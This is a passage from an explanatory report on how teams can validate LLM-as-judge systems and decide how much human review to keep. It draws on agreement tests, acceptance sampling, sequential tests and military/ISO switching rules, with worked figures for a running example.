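This version is much harder for the judge in the running example to pass. If the reviewers are flawless, alpha is 1 and the margin is zero, so the judge fails if it makes any mistake. If each reviewer instead independently misses 10% of bad outputs and wrongly fails 0.5% of good ones, alpha is about 0.70 for three reviewers and 0.44 when the judge replaces one of them. That is a drop of 0.26, and the margin allows only 0.03. The same judge would pass the plain alt-test against the same reviewers. The results differ because chance-corrected agreement gives much more weight to rare bad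 outputs.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, the number rose to 95. About 100 items were often enough, and whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. In simulations where the correct labels were known, the new test made more correct decisions than either the alt-test or the statistical Turing test. But none of these tests can detect a mistake that the judge shares with all the reviewers, and a judge that is more accurate than the reviewers may fail for disagreeing with them.

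A model is more likely to pass a test if its prompt is chosen for scoring best on the same data used for the test. For example, in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) scored German students' written answers against 103 criteria, using many combinations of model and prompt. The best combination for each criterion could replace one human rater without reducing agreement on 91 criteria, and at least one combination passed the alt-test on 90. But only 14.6% of all their results showed no drop in agreement.

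Baumartz and colleagues describe their best results as an upper bound on what was possible. A company that used their method to approve a judge might select one that passed by chance. If 50 unsuitable combinations each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one passed. Real combinations are not independent, so the risk is smaller, but the company should still choose its judge on one set of outputs and test it on another. They also found that models could match human agreement more easily on tasks where the raters agreed less, so a pass may reflect a poorly defined criterion.

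### When people disagree too

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), political scientists defend using people's agreement with each other as the benchmark. They repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a passage concerns gun control. Three doctoral students and 13 models applied the same written instructions to 100 texts from each study.

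Agreement between models and people closely tracked agreement among people. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students averaged 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues held back one student's labels and divided the texts by whether the other two students agreed. In the seven more reliable studies, models matched the third student on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they didn't. The researchers then rewrote one study's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that. Two small models did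 worse with the longer instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement with a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's error, and that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human labels. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. The three students, who were also the researchers, had no training or practice on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so experienced reviewers might have set a higher standard. Comparisons with specialists and with labels from the original studies didn't suggest that the students were unusual, but covered only a few of the tasks. People and models can also find the same texts difficult and make the same mistakes on easy ones.

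The experiment with clearer instructions is probably the most useful part for a company thinking of cutting review. If reviewers often disagree, the company should first find out whether its instructions are vague. Otherwise a model judge could match the reviewers only because nobody has clearly defined a bad output.

### Using the judge to supplement people

Kim rejects the goal of replacing human reviewers, at least where errors are serious, and proposes using the judge to learn more from fewer human ratings. In Kim's two-stage design, the judge rates every item and people rate a random subset. The team uses the judge's ratings to predict the human rating of every item, then corrects the average prediction by the average difference between human and predicted ratings in the subset. Because the team controls which items people rate, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't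 make it invalid.

The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. If N is the number of items the judge rates, the number that people have to rate for the precision of n* human ratings alone is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

In Kim's example, the goal is the precision of 200 human ratings, and R² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65, since 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3) = 64.5. More judge ratings would save little, because people would still have to rate at least n*(1 − R²) items, here 200 × 0.3 = 60.

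If the judge predicts human ratings well for some kinds of items and poorly for others, people can rate more of the items it predicts poorly. In another of Kim's examples, R² was 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan had people rate 94 items, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. A badly divided plan needed 195 ratings for the same precision. The gain over sampling both halves at the same rate is much smaller, at most 13% in the cases Kim tried.

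The design's main weakness is that R² has to come from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates it, people will rate too few items, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The design also treats human ratings as correct.

An R² of 0.7 is a lot to assume for a judge of rare faults. The table shows how many random human checks a team would need to estimate the day's base rate as precisely as 1,000 checks would without a judge. In each case, the judge rates all 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad.

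| Judge | Errors a day | Agreement rate | R² | Human checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 200 outputs at random | 392 | 96.1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Running example | 296 | 97.0% | 0.16 | 857 |
| Catches all 200 bad outputs, with 200 false alarms | 200 | 98.0% | 0.49 | 537 |
| Catches 170 bad outputs, with 30 false alarms | 60 | 99.4% | 0.72 | 305 |

The judge that fails outputs at random agrees with reviewers 96% of the time and fails the right number of outputs, but it saves no human work. The judge in the running example saves about a seventh of it. Only the last judge matches Kim's assumption, and it makes far fewer errors than the others.

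### The limit on savings

A theorem in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains why the savings are small for the first three judges. It applies to pass or fail scores when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it is judging. R² is then at most 0.5, so even the best unbiased estimate can't reduce the number of human labels by more than half. If a model's score is its share of good outputs, an agreement rate no higher than that score means that the judge makes at least as many errors as there are bad outputs. The judge in the running example makes 296 errors and there are 200 bad outputs, so the limit applies despite its 97% agreement rate.

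Kim's example implies a saving of up to 3.3 times, which requires a judge that makes fewer errors than the model it judges. The two results are consistent, but a team can't assume Kim's figures apply to a new model that is as capable as its judge. Dorner and colleagues also proved a more general version of their limit. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model, for example, the greatest possible saving rises from two times to four.

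In practice, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings were often well below twofold. They used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The possible saving exceeded twofold only when the judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving was slightly above twofold for Llama 3 70B, which was only five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

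These models are old, but the proof depends on how capable the judge is relative to the model being judged, not on how capable either is in absolute terms. A better judge brings little benefit if the model it judges has improved as much. Dorner and colleagues allow for larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The proof also assumes that people label a uniform random sample, so other ways of sampling might do somewhat better.

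*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies one of those other ways, in which earlier results influence which models people compare next. A judge's predictions made the rankings more precise and could reduce how often a platform has to use models that are expensive or unpopular with users. With a perfect judge, the chance of choosing such a model could fall towards zero. The paper concludes that human sampling remains important with real judges. It extends the method to a setting the 2024 proof did not cover, but it doesn't overturn the limit.

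Supplementing people in this way also doesn't stop individual bad outputs. In the running example, the 857 random checks would give a good estimate of the day's base rate, but most of the judge's misses would still go out.

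## Acceptance sampling: how many checks support an error limit

A team that wants to cut review has to decide how many outputs people will still check, and how many errors among them would make the team go back to checking everything. Manufacturers who receive parts by the thousand have long used acceptance sampling for the same problem. Inspectors check a random sample from each batch, then accept or reject the whole batch based on the number of defects they find. According to the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the method goes back to Harold Dodge and the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Bullets had to be tested to reduce the risk of failures in battle, but testing used them up, so inspectors could test only a sample.

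The method also works for paperwork. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) lists data, records and administrative procedures among its uses, and so does the international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*. For an AI judge, a batch could be all the outputs the judge passes in a day, and an error would be a miss. In the running example, that batch has 9,704 outputs and 100 misses, an error rate of 1.03%.

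### A sampling plan and its curve

A single sampling plan consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. Reviewers check n outputs at random, and the team accepts the batch if they find no more than c errors. If a share p of a large batch is bad, the number of errors in the sample follows a binomial distribution, so

probability of accepting = sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

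where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take a plan with n = 125 and c = 3. At an error rate of 1%, the probabilities of finding 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors are 28.5%, 35.9%, 22.5% and 9.3%, so the plan accepts about 96% of such batches. Repeating the calculation for other error rates gives the plan's operating characteristic curve:

| True error rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
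|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches accepted | 99.6% | 96.3% | 75.9% | 48.1% | 25.9% | 12.4% | 5.4% |

The Department of Defense's curves use a simpler formula, the Poisson approximation, for samples larger than 80. It gives 13.0% at an error rate of 5%.

With this plan, the team in the running example would accept the judge's verdicts on about 96% of days. If the base rate rose from 2% to 10%, the judge would pass 9,320 outputs, 500 of them wrongly. At that error rate of 5.4%, the team would accept the verdicts on only about 9% of days, so a daily check of 125 outputs would probably reveal a change of that size on the first day.

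The plan is much worse at detecting a useless judge. If a judge passed every output, 2% of the outputs it passed would be errors, and the plan would accept its batches 76% of the time. Acceptance sampling measures the quality of the outputs that the judge passes, which may be high only because few of the outputs it received were bad.

### Who bears the risk

The producer's risk is the chance that a plan rejects a batch of acceptable quality, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts a batch of some stated unacceptable quality. If the team considers a 1% error rate acceptable and a 5% rate unacceptable, the plan above has a producer's risk of 3.7% and a consumer's risk of 12.4%. When a company reviews its own AI's work, the producer's risk is mostly wasted effort, because reviewers go through a whole day of outputs that were fine. The people who receive the bad outputs bear the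 consumer's risk.

Published tables usually list plans by their acceptance quality limit, or AQL, which is the worst average error rate that still counts as satisfactory over a long series of batches. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 43*, a plan accepts about 95% of batches whose error rate equals the AQL. This fixes one point near the top of the curve, where the supplier's interests lie, and leaves open how quickly the curve falls after that. All three of these plans accept at least 95% of batches with 1% errors:

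| True error rate | n = 5, c = 0 | n = 125, c = 3 | n = 500, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 75.9% | 45.7% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 12.4% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A supplier with 1% errors would do about equally well under any of these plans, but a user would do far worse under the smallest, which accepts most batches even when a tenth of the items are bad. Baudin (2017) complains in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* that most people mistake the AQL for an upper limit on the errors in accepted goods. A manager who hears that a judge "passed at an AQL of 1%" could easily do the same.

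ISO relies on commercial pressure to make up for this weakness. The stated purpose of its scheme is to use the cost and embarrassment of rejected batches to push suppliers to keep their average quality at least as good as the AQL. This approach needs a long series of batches and rules for switching between stricter and looser plans. For a single batch, both standards advise users to consult the operating characteristic curve. A first decision to cut review is closer to the single-batch case, so the team should start from the error rate it most wants to avoid and choose a plan that seldom accepts batches with that rate.

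A separate standard from the standards organisation ASTM, E1994, covers replacing full inspection with sampling. Its plans are designed to protect the consumer, and some do this by limiting the average outgoing quality, which is the average error rate after inspectors have corrected the errors in their samples and checked every item in the rejected batches. With n = 125 and c = 3, this average can't exceed about 1.6%, however bad the incoming batches are, because the plan sends the worst ones to full review. The limit holds only if reviewers find every error in the rejected batches, and real reviewers miss some.

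It also holds only on average, and it removes few errors when the judge performs as expected. In the running example, the team would reject the day's outputs about 4% of the time, and reviewers would check an average of about 520 outputs a day instead of 10,000. About 95 of the 100 daily misses would still go out.

### Plans that tolerate no errors

Many people would rather accept a batch only if the sample contains no errors at all. The probability of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, set this probability to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

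95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If n checks find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 10% after 30 clean checks and 1% after 300. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes exactly 299 clean checks, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

A zero-error plan needs the fewest checks for a given limit, but it often rejects judges that meet the limit comfortably. Each plan in this table has at most a 5% chance of accepting a batch with 1% errors:

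| Errors allowed | Checks needed | Accepted if the true rate is 0.1% | Accepted if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

A judge with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail the zero-error plan about a quarter of the time. Allowing one error reduces that to 8% but requires 174 more checks. Even with three errors allowed, a judge with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail more than half the time, so a team that expects that rate needs either a larger sample or a limit above 1%.

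Clean samples are also weak evidence about rare errors. If an error occurs once in 1,000 outputs, 250 checks will find no errors 78% of the time, because 0.999²⁵⁰ = 0.78. A product with 10,000 outputs a day would produce ten such errors daily. Reviewers would need 2,995 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The Department of Defense restricts its tables to AQLs of 0.01% or higher and warns against combining strict limits with small samples. At an AQL of 0.1%, its smallest sample is 125.

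At very low error rates, sampling does little to improve a batch. Baudin considers a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with 3 defects in its last million. Without inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding them all good raises that to 99.7%. Baudin concludes that any defect from such a supplier should trigger full inspection, because it is strong evidence that something has changed.

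### Minor, major and critical errors

Under a single limit for all errors, a misplaced comma counts as much as dangerous medical advice. The Department of Defense divides defects into three classes. A critical defect is likely to make a product hazardous or stop an important system from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause the product to fail or make it much less useful, and a minor defect has little effect on its use. Each class can have its own AQL, and inspectors can use one sample for all three if it is large enough for the class that needs the most checks.

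Suppose reviewers check 300 of the outputs the judge passed in a day and record the most serious error in each. The team wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is at the limit for any class.

| Class | Example | Limit | Errors allowed in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Clumsy formatting | 5% | 8 |
| Major | Wrong answer to the user's question | 2% | 1 |
| Critical | Advice that could injure someone | 1% | 0 |

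Even the last row's limit of 1% allows 97 pieces of dangerous advice a day among the running example's 9,704 passed outputs. If the team could tolerate no more than one in 10,000, it would need 29,956 clean checks, or about three days of full review. Random sampling of a few hundred outputs can support limits on common errors, but for critical errors the team also needs other safeguards, such as mandatory review of the topics where they could occur.

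An error limit above zero does not permit a team to release errors it knows about. The Department of Defense states that an AQL gives a contractor no right to supply any defective unit. A team that finds one piece of dangerous advice should deal with it and look for its cause, even if the sampling plan allows some errors.

### Choosing the limit from costs

The tables above take the limit as given, but a team can derive it from the costs of reviews and errors. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who strongly influenced manufacturing, proposed a simple rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets it out. Let k₁ be the cost of checking one item and k₂ the cost of letting a bad one through. A check always costs k₁ and saves k₂ with probability p, so it pays for itself only if

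p > k₁ / k₂

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $500, the break-even error rate is 0.4%. It is cheapest to check nothing below that rate and everything above it. This rule is called "all or none" because every check has the same expected value, so if one is worthwhile, all of them are.

In the running example, the error rate among the outputs the judge passes is well above the break-even rate. Checking all 9,704 passed outputs would cost about $19,400 a day, while the judge's 100 misses would cost $50,000. The rule would favour no checking only if the judge missed fewer than 39 bad outputs a day. But if an error cost $100 instead of $500, the break-even rate would be 2%, and the team should stop checking the outputs its current judge passes. Whether a 97% agreement rate is good enough therefore depends on the cost of an error, which many teams have never estimated.

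That cost is hard to estimate. Baudin points out that most of it is damage to a company's reputation. Deming's version assumes that someone tests the final product before it ships, so the cost of a bad part is the cost of a repair. Most AI outputs have no such test, so the $500 has to include any harm to the user.

Companies can also check too much. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every incoming circuit at $0.30 each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would save money only if more than 1% of the circuits were bad, and the actual rate was 0.015%. The testing wasted almost $18 per television.

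The rule's most important assumption is that the process is stable, with errors occurring at a steady average rate. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that this is true. It often isn't true of an AI judge, since a model upgrade or a new kind of input can suddenly change the error rate. When the rate varies from batch to batch, a check also provides evidence about the outputs that nobody has checked.

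For example, suppose the judge passes 10,000 outputs a day. On most days 0.2% of them are bad, but on one day in ten, which nobody can predict, 5% are. Each review costs $2 and each error $500, as before. If the team rejects a batch, reviewers check all of it.

| Policy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | $34,000 |
| Check everything | $20,000 |
| Check 125, accept with 0 errors | $13,100 |
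| Check 125, accept with up to 1 error | $11,600 |
| Check 125, accept with up to 2 errors | $12,200 |
| Check 125, accept with up to 3 errors | $13,900 |

Applying Deming's rule to the average error rate of 0.68% would mean checking everything. All four sampling plans are much cheaper, because they send most of the bad days to full review and few of the good ones. If the team knew exactly which days were bad, the cost would be $11,000, and the best plan comes within about $600 of that. If the error rate were 0.68% every day, a sample would provide no useful information about the rest of the batch, and full checking would be cheapest, as Deming's rule implies. Sampling is worth its cost when the team doesn't know whether the judge is stable, as is the case for most teams that have just introduced one.

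The costs also determine the acceptance number. Allowing three errors would let through about one bad day in eight, each costing nearly $250,000, while allowing none would send 22% of the good days to full review.

### Sample sizes for agreement coefficients

Some teams set their requirement as an agreement coefficient instead of an error rate, which needs different calculations. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of human ratings needed to estimate the intraclass correlation between an LLM judge's ratings and people's to within a chosen margin, with a chosen probability. It also tests seven ways of selecting the items people rate, and reports up to 41% better precision than with random selection.

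The formula assumes normally distributed ratings and a fairly large sample, according to Unell and colleagues' poster. If 90% of outputs are rated "fine", the ratings are far from normally distributed, so the formula could give too small a sample size for testing a judge that looks for rare faults.

In *Metric Match*, several of the same researchers (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) deliberately give up random sampling. Other AI models rate every item, and the program calculates how well the judge agrees with them overall. It then draws 20 random subsets and selects the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure. People rate only that subset. Across 15 datasets and four coefficients, the estimates were on average 18.7% closer to the true value than with an ordinary random sample, and the same accuracy took 32.5% fewer human ratings.

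The gain was smaller when deciding whether a judge exceeded a deployment threshold. The method did better than random selection in 65% of comparisons. It also assumes that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is typical of its agreement with people, which may not hold if the models share blind spots. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) reduces human checking in a more conventional way, by dividing the items into groups and sampling from each. For a decision with serious consequences, random selection with known probabilities has the advantage that its risks don't depend on how other models behave.

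### Stopping when the figures look good

The risks calculated so far assume that the team fixed the sample size before it started. Staff often watch a running agreement rate on a dashboard instead, and propose cutting review as soon as it reaches a target. This gives the rate many chances to reach the target by luck.

Suppose the target is 97% but the judge's true agreement rate is 95%. If the team checks 200 outputs and then looks once, the judge has a 12% chance of reaching the target. If the team instead looks after every check from the 50th onwards and stops as soon as the judge reaches the target, the chance is 46%. The running rate varies most when there are few checks, so more than half of these false successes come at the first look. Adding a confidence interval to the dashboard doesn't solve this, because an ordinary 95% interval recalculated after each check is certain to exclude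 the true rate at some point if checking continues long enough.

Restarting a failed test has the same effect. A team that requires 299 clean checks in a row, and restarts the count after each error, will eventually approve any judge that isn't always wrong. A judge with a 1% error rate would need about 1,900 checks on average to produce such a run, or about eight days at 250 checks a day.

Reviewers can safely stop early once the remaining checks cannot change the decision. With n = 125 and c = 3, for example, they can stop at the fourth error. The Department of Defense also offers double sampling plans, in which inspectors take a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. The acceptance numbers in these plans are set to allow for the second sample, and the plans need fewer checks on average than single sampling plans.

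In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald extended this idea to a decision after every item. His sequential test compares two error rates, for example an acceptable 1% and an unacceptable 5%. It keeps a running ratio of how probable the results would be at 5% to how probable they would be at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and each good output multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96. For a producer's risk of about 5% and a consumer's risk of about 10%, the team

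- rejects the batch when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18
- accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) = 0.105
- continues checking in between.

With no errors, the test accepts the batch after 55 checks, and each error adds about 40 more. Three errors in the first 49 checks lead to rejection. On average, the test takes about 85 checks when the error rate is 1% and roughly 70 when it is 5%. The fixed plan has similar risks and takes 125. The test can run much longer when the true rate is between 1% and 5%, so teams usually set a maximum number of checks.

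With Wald's test, the team has to specify a yes-or-no question in advance. An anytime-valid interval, also called a confidence sequence, is more flexible. It has a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout the checking, so the team can look at the results as often as it likes and stop for any reason.

One way to construct such an interval is to imagine a gambler who bets on the result of each check. To test whether the agreement rate could be 95%, the gambler starts with $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the rate were 95%. If it is, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, no matter how many checks the team makes. So if the gambler reaches $20, the team can rule out a rate of 95%. The team repeats this test for every possible rate, and the interval is the range of rates not yet ruled out.

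*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a way of choosing which items people check. As each item arrives, AI judges rate it, and a program predicts how uncertain the human label is. Uncertain items are more likely to go to a person, but every item has some minimum chance. To correct for the uneven selection, the method weights each human label by one over its probability of selection, so a label that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. As in Kim's two-stage design, poor AI ratings make the estimate less precise but don't invalidate it.

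One test of the method measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. The true rate was about 62%. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative that also allowed continuous monitoring.

An ordinary interval of that width would take only about 360 labels from a simple random sample, if the team chose the sample size beforehand and looked at the results only once. Simulations by Gao and colleagues show a similar penalty for being able to stop at any time. With about 2,000 labels, their anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide, while an interval designed for a single look at the end was 3.4 points wide. A team that can commit to a sample size should do so, and use anytime-valid methods only for dashboards that people will watch anyway.

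Gao and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct and that the mix of items and the judges' behaviour stay the same. Their interval, like an ordinary one, may therefore not hold for next month's outputs.

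## Switching rules: when to reduce, restore or stop sampling

Switching rules use the results of earlier batches to set how much inspectors check, which a plan for accepting or rejecting a single day's outputs does not do. Inspectors check less after a long run of good batches, check more after several bad ones, and stop relying on samples if quality stays poor. For a team with an AI judge, these rules are the closest thing in industrial practice to a written procedure for reducing and restoring human review.

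### The rules and where they come from

The rules come from a US military standard, MIL-STD-105. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, trace the standard to a 1950 compromise between the wartime schemes of the US Army and Navy. The Department of Defense revised it four times, the last in 1989. ISO published its own version in 1974, and the sampling tables have hardly changed since the beginning.

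The current international standard is the third edition of ISO 2859-1, which ISO lists as published in January 2026. However, Vandenbemden wrote in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (April 2026) that the final draft, approved in December 2025, still needed corrections before publication. The new edition still covers paperwork as well as goods, according to ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*.

Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer errors, and reduced inspection uses a much smaller sample. For the earlier plan of 125 checks with up to 3 errors, the tightened version allows 2 errors in 125 checks and the reduced version needs only 50 checks. (For a batch of 9,704 outputs, the tables would normally require 200 checks. The smaller plan keeps the figures here comparable with the earlier ones.)

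| Move | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 batches rejected out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | 5 batches in a row accepted |
| Normal to reduced, 1989 military edition | 10 batches in a row accepted, with few enough errors in total |
| Normal to reduced, ISO since 1999 | Switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch rejected |
| Tightened to no sampling | 5 batches rejected in total while on tightened inspection |

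The Department of Defense's 1989 text and the chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* give the same rules for every switch except the one to reduced inspection. For that switch, the military text also requires that production be steady and that someone consider reduced inspection desirable. Irregular production or any other good reason is enough to end reduced inspection. After sampling stops, it can resume only once the supplier has taken corrective action, and it resumes at the tightened level.

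Inspectors apply the rules separately to each class of error, so a judge could be on reduced inspection for clumsy formatting and tightened inspection for wrong answers. For critical defects, the Department of Defense's 1963 edition lets the buyer require a check of every item, whatever the supplier's record.

### Earning reduced inspection

Ten accepted batches are not strong evidence of a low error rate, because the normal plan accepts many mediocre batches. The military standard therefore also limits the total number of errors in the ten samples. Brown and Rutemiller's *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D* (1973) gives an example with an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 1.5%, in which 50 items are checked per batch and a batch is accepted with up to 2 errors. The limit for all ten samples combined is 3 errors. If the supplier's error rate is 1.5%, ten accepted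 batches meet that limit only 9% of the time.

ISO replaced this limit with the switching score in 1999. The score starts at zero. If the plan allows two or more errors, a batch adds 3 points if it would also have passed at the next stricter AQL and otherwise resets the score to zero. If the plan allows one error or none, an accepted batch adds 2 points and a rejected one resets the score. A supplier therefore needs at least 10 good batches in a row to reach 30 points under the first rule, and at least 15 under the second.

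A 2011 amendment from ISO lets the responsible authority accept ten accepted batches in place of the score. This shortcut makes a large difference. With the plan of 125 checks, the next stricter AQL allows 2 errors instead of 3, and a judge's chances of qualifying after its first ten batches are:

| True error rate | Ten batches accepted | Switching score of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 77% |
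| 1% | 68% | 25% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.2% |

The judge in the running example has an error rate of about 1% among the outputs it passes, the same as the AQL. Under the score, it would probably not qualify for reduced inspection in its first ten days. A team that wants reduced inspection most of the time needs a judge with an error rate clearly below the AQL.

Qualifying for reduced inspection takes longer than losing it because starting it late does much less harm than ending it late. If the team starts reduced inspection a week late, it makes 75 unnecessary checks a day. If the error rate rises to 4% and the team restores normal inspection a week late, nearly 400 bad outputs a day could go out in the meantime. The team also has to react to slight signs of trouble because, at a 4% error rate, a sample of 50 contains no more than one error 40% of the time.

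### Twenty-four days under the rules

Suppose that 0.5% of the outputs a judge passes are bad, until a model update on day 15 raises the rate to 4%. The team uses the 1989 military rules and, when it rejects a batch, checks all of that day's outputs. One plausible run looks like this:

| Day | Inspection | Checks a day | Errors found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Normal | 125 | 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | All accepted, so reduced from day 11 |
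| 11–14 | Reduced | 50 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | All accepted |
| 15 | Reduced | 50 | 2 | Accepted, but normal from day 16 |
| 16 | Normal | 125 | 5 | Rejected |
| 17 | Normal | 125 | 3 | Accepted |
| 18 | Normal | 125 | 6 | Rejected, so tightened from day 19 |
| 19–20 | Tightened | 125 | 4, 5 | Both rejected |
| 21 | Tightened | 125 | 2 | Accepted |
| 22–24 | Tightened | 125 | 6, 5, 7 | All rejected, so sampling stops |

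Under the military tables, a batch on reduced inspection with 2 or 3 errors in 50 checks is accepted, but reduced inspection ends, as on day 15. ISO removed this middle range in 1999.

The team noticed the change on the first day, but under the rules, sampling stopped only after ten days. The team checked every output on the seven days when batches were rejected, so most of the new errors did not go out. More than 1,100 still went out on the three days after the update when batches were accepted. If the team had returned to full checking when the model changed, its reviewers could have caught those too.

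### How the scheme behaves in the long run

The results of a single run depend on luck, so Brown and Rutemiller calculated long-run averages by treating the scheme as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Each state therefore includes the recent history the rules need, such as "normal inspection, one rejection two batches ago". The sampling plan gives the probability of accepting the next batch, and so the probability of moving to each next state.

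In their main example, a manufacturer sends metal castings in batches of 150, and the AQL and the actual share of bad castings are both 4%. On average, the 1963 rules stop sampling after 671 batches. Of these, 431 are on normal inspection, 206 on reduced and 24 on tightened, and the manufacturer checks the other 10 in full after the stop. If only 2% of castings are bad, nearly all batches are on reduced inspection. If 8% are bad, inspectors reject more than half of the batches and sampling soon ends. Inspection costs rise by 67% when the share of bad castings goes from 4% to 5%.

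In the model, any supplier with a constant error rate above zero will also reach the stop rule eventually, if only by chance. Suppliers exactly at the AQL took an average of about 100 to nearly 13,000 batches to reach it, depending on the plan. Brown and Rutemiller concluded that the rules might be too severe on acceptable suppliers, as Japanese critics had already argued.

The stop rule later became milder. In 1963, sampling stopped after ten batches in a row on tightened inspection, however many of them passed. The 1989 edition requires five rejections instead, a change that the Japanese Standards Association had made earlier. For the plan of 125 checks, leaving reduced inspection aside, the same method gives:

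| True error rate | Average batches before tightened inspection | Chance that tightened inspection ends in a stop, 1963 rule | Same, 1989 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 215 | 18% | 3% |
| 2% | 10 | 85% | 79% |
| 4% | 3 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The newer rule stops far fewer acceptable suppliers than the older one and almost as many poor ones. In the running example, the 2% row also describes a judge that passes every output. That judge's work would pass a single day's sample 76% of the time, but under the switching rules the judge would typically be on tightened inspection after about ten days and would then probably reach the stop rule.

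These rules therefore supply much of the protection that an AQL lacks on its own. Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics* (1975) gives the long-run share of batches that the full scheme accepts. For a plan with 200 checks, up to 2 errors allowed and an AQL of 0.4%, the scheme accepts 95% of batches when the error rate equals the AQL, about the same as the normal plan alone. At twice the AQL, the scheme accepts 48% of batches, compared with 78% for the normal plan alone. At three times the AQL, it accepts 24%, compared with 57%. A team that takes a sample size from the tables but ignores the switching rules loses this added protection.

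A simpler scheme, much easier for staff to remember, might do nearly as well. Brown and Rutemiller proposed dropping the limits on total errors, so that inspection can be reduced after ten accepted batches from the start of normal inspection, or fourteen after a rejection. In their calculations, this version usually accepted more good batches than the military scheme and a similar share of bad ones.

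### Skipping whole batches

Skip-lot inspection goes further than reduced inspection because some batches, chosen at random, are not checked at all. ISO (2005) covered it in a separate standard, which set out how both the supplier and the product qualify and how skip-lot inspection can be interrupted or withdrawn. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 adds it to the main switching rules.

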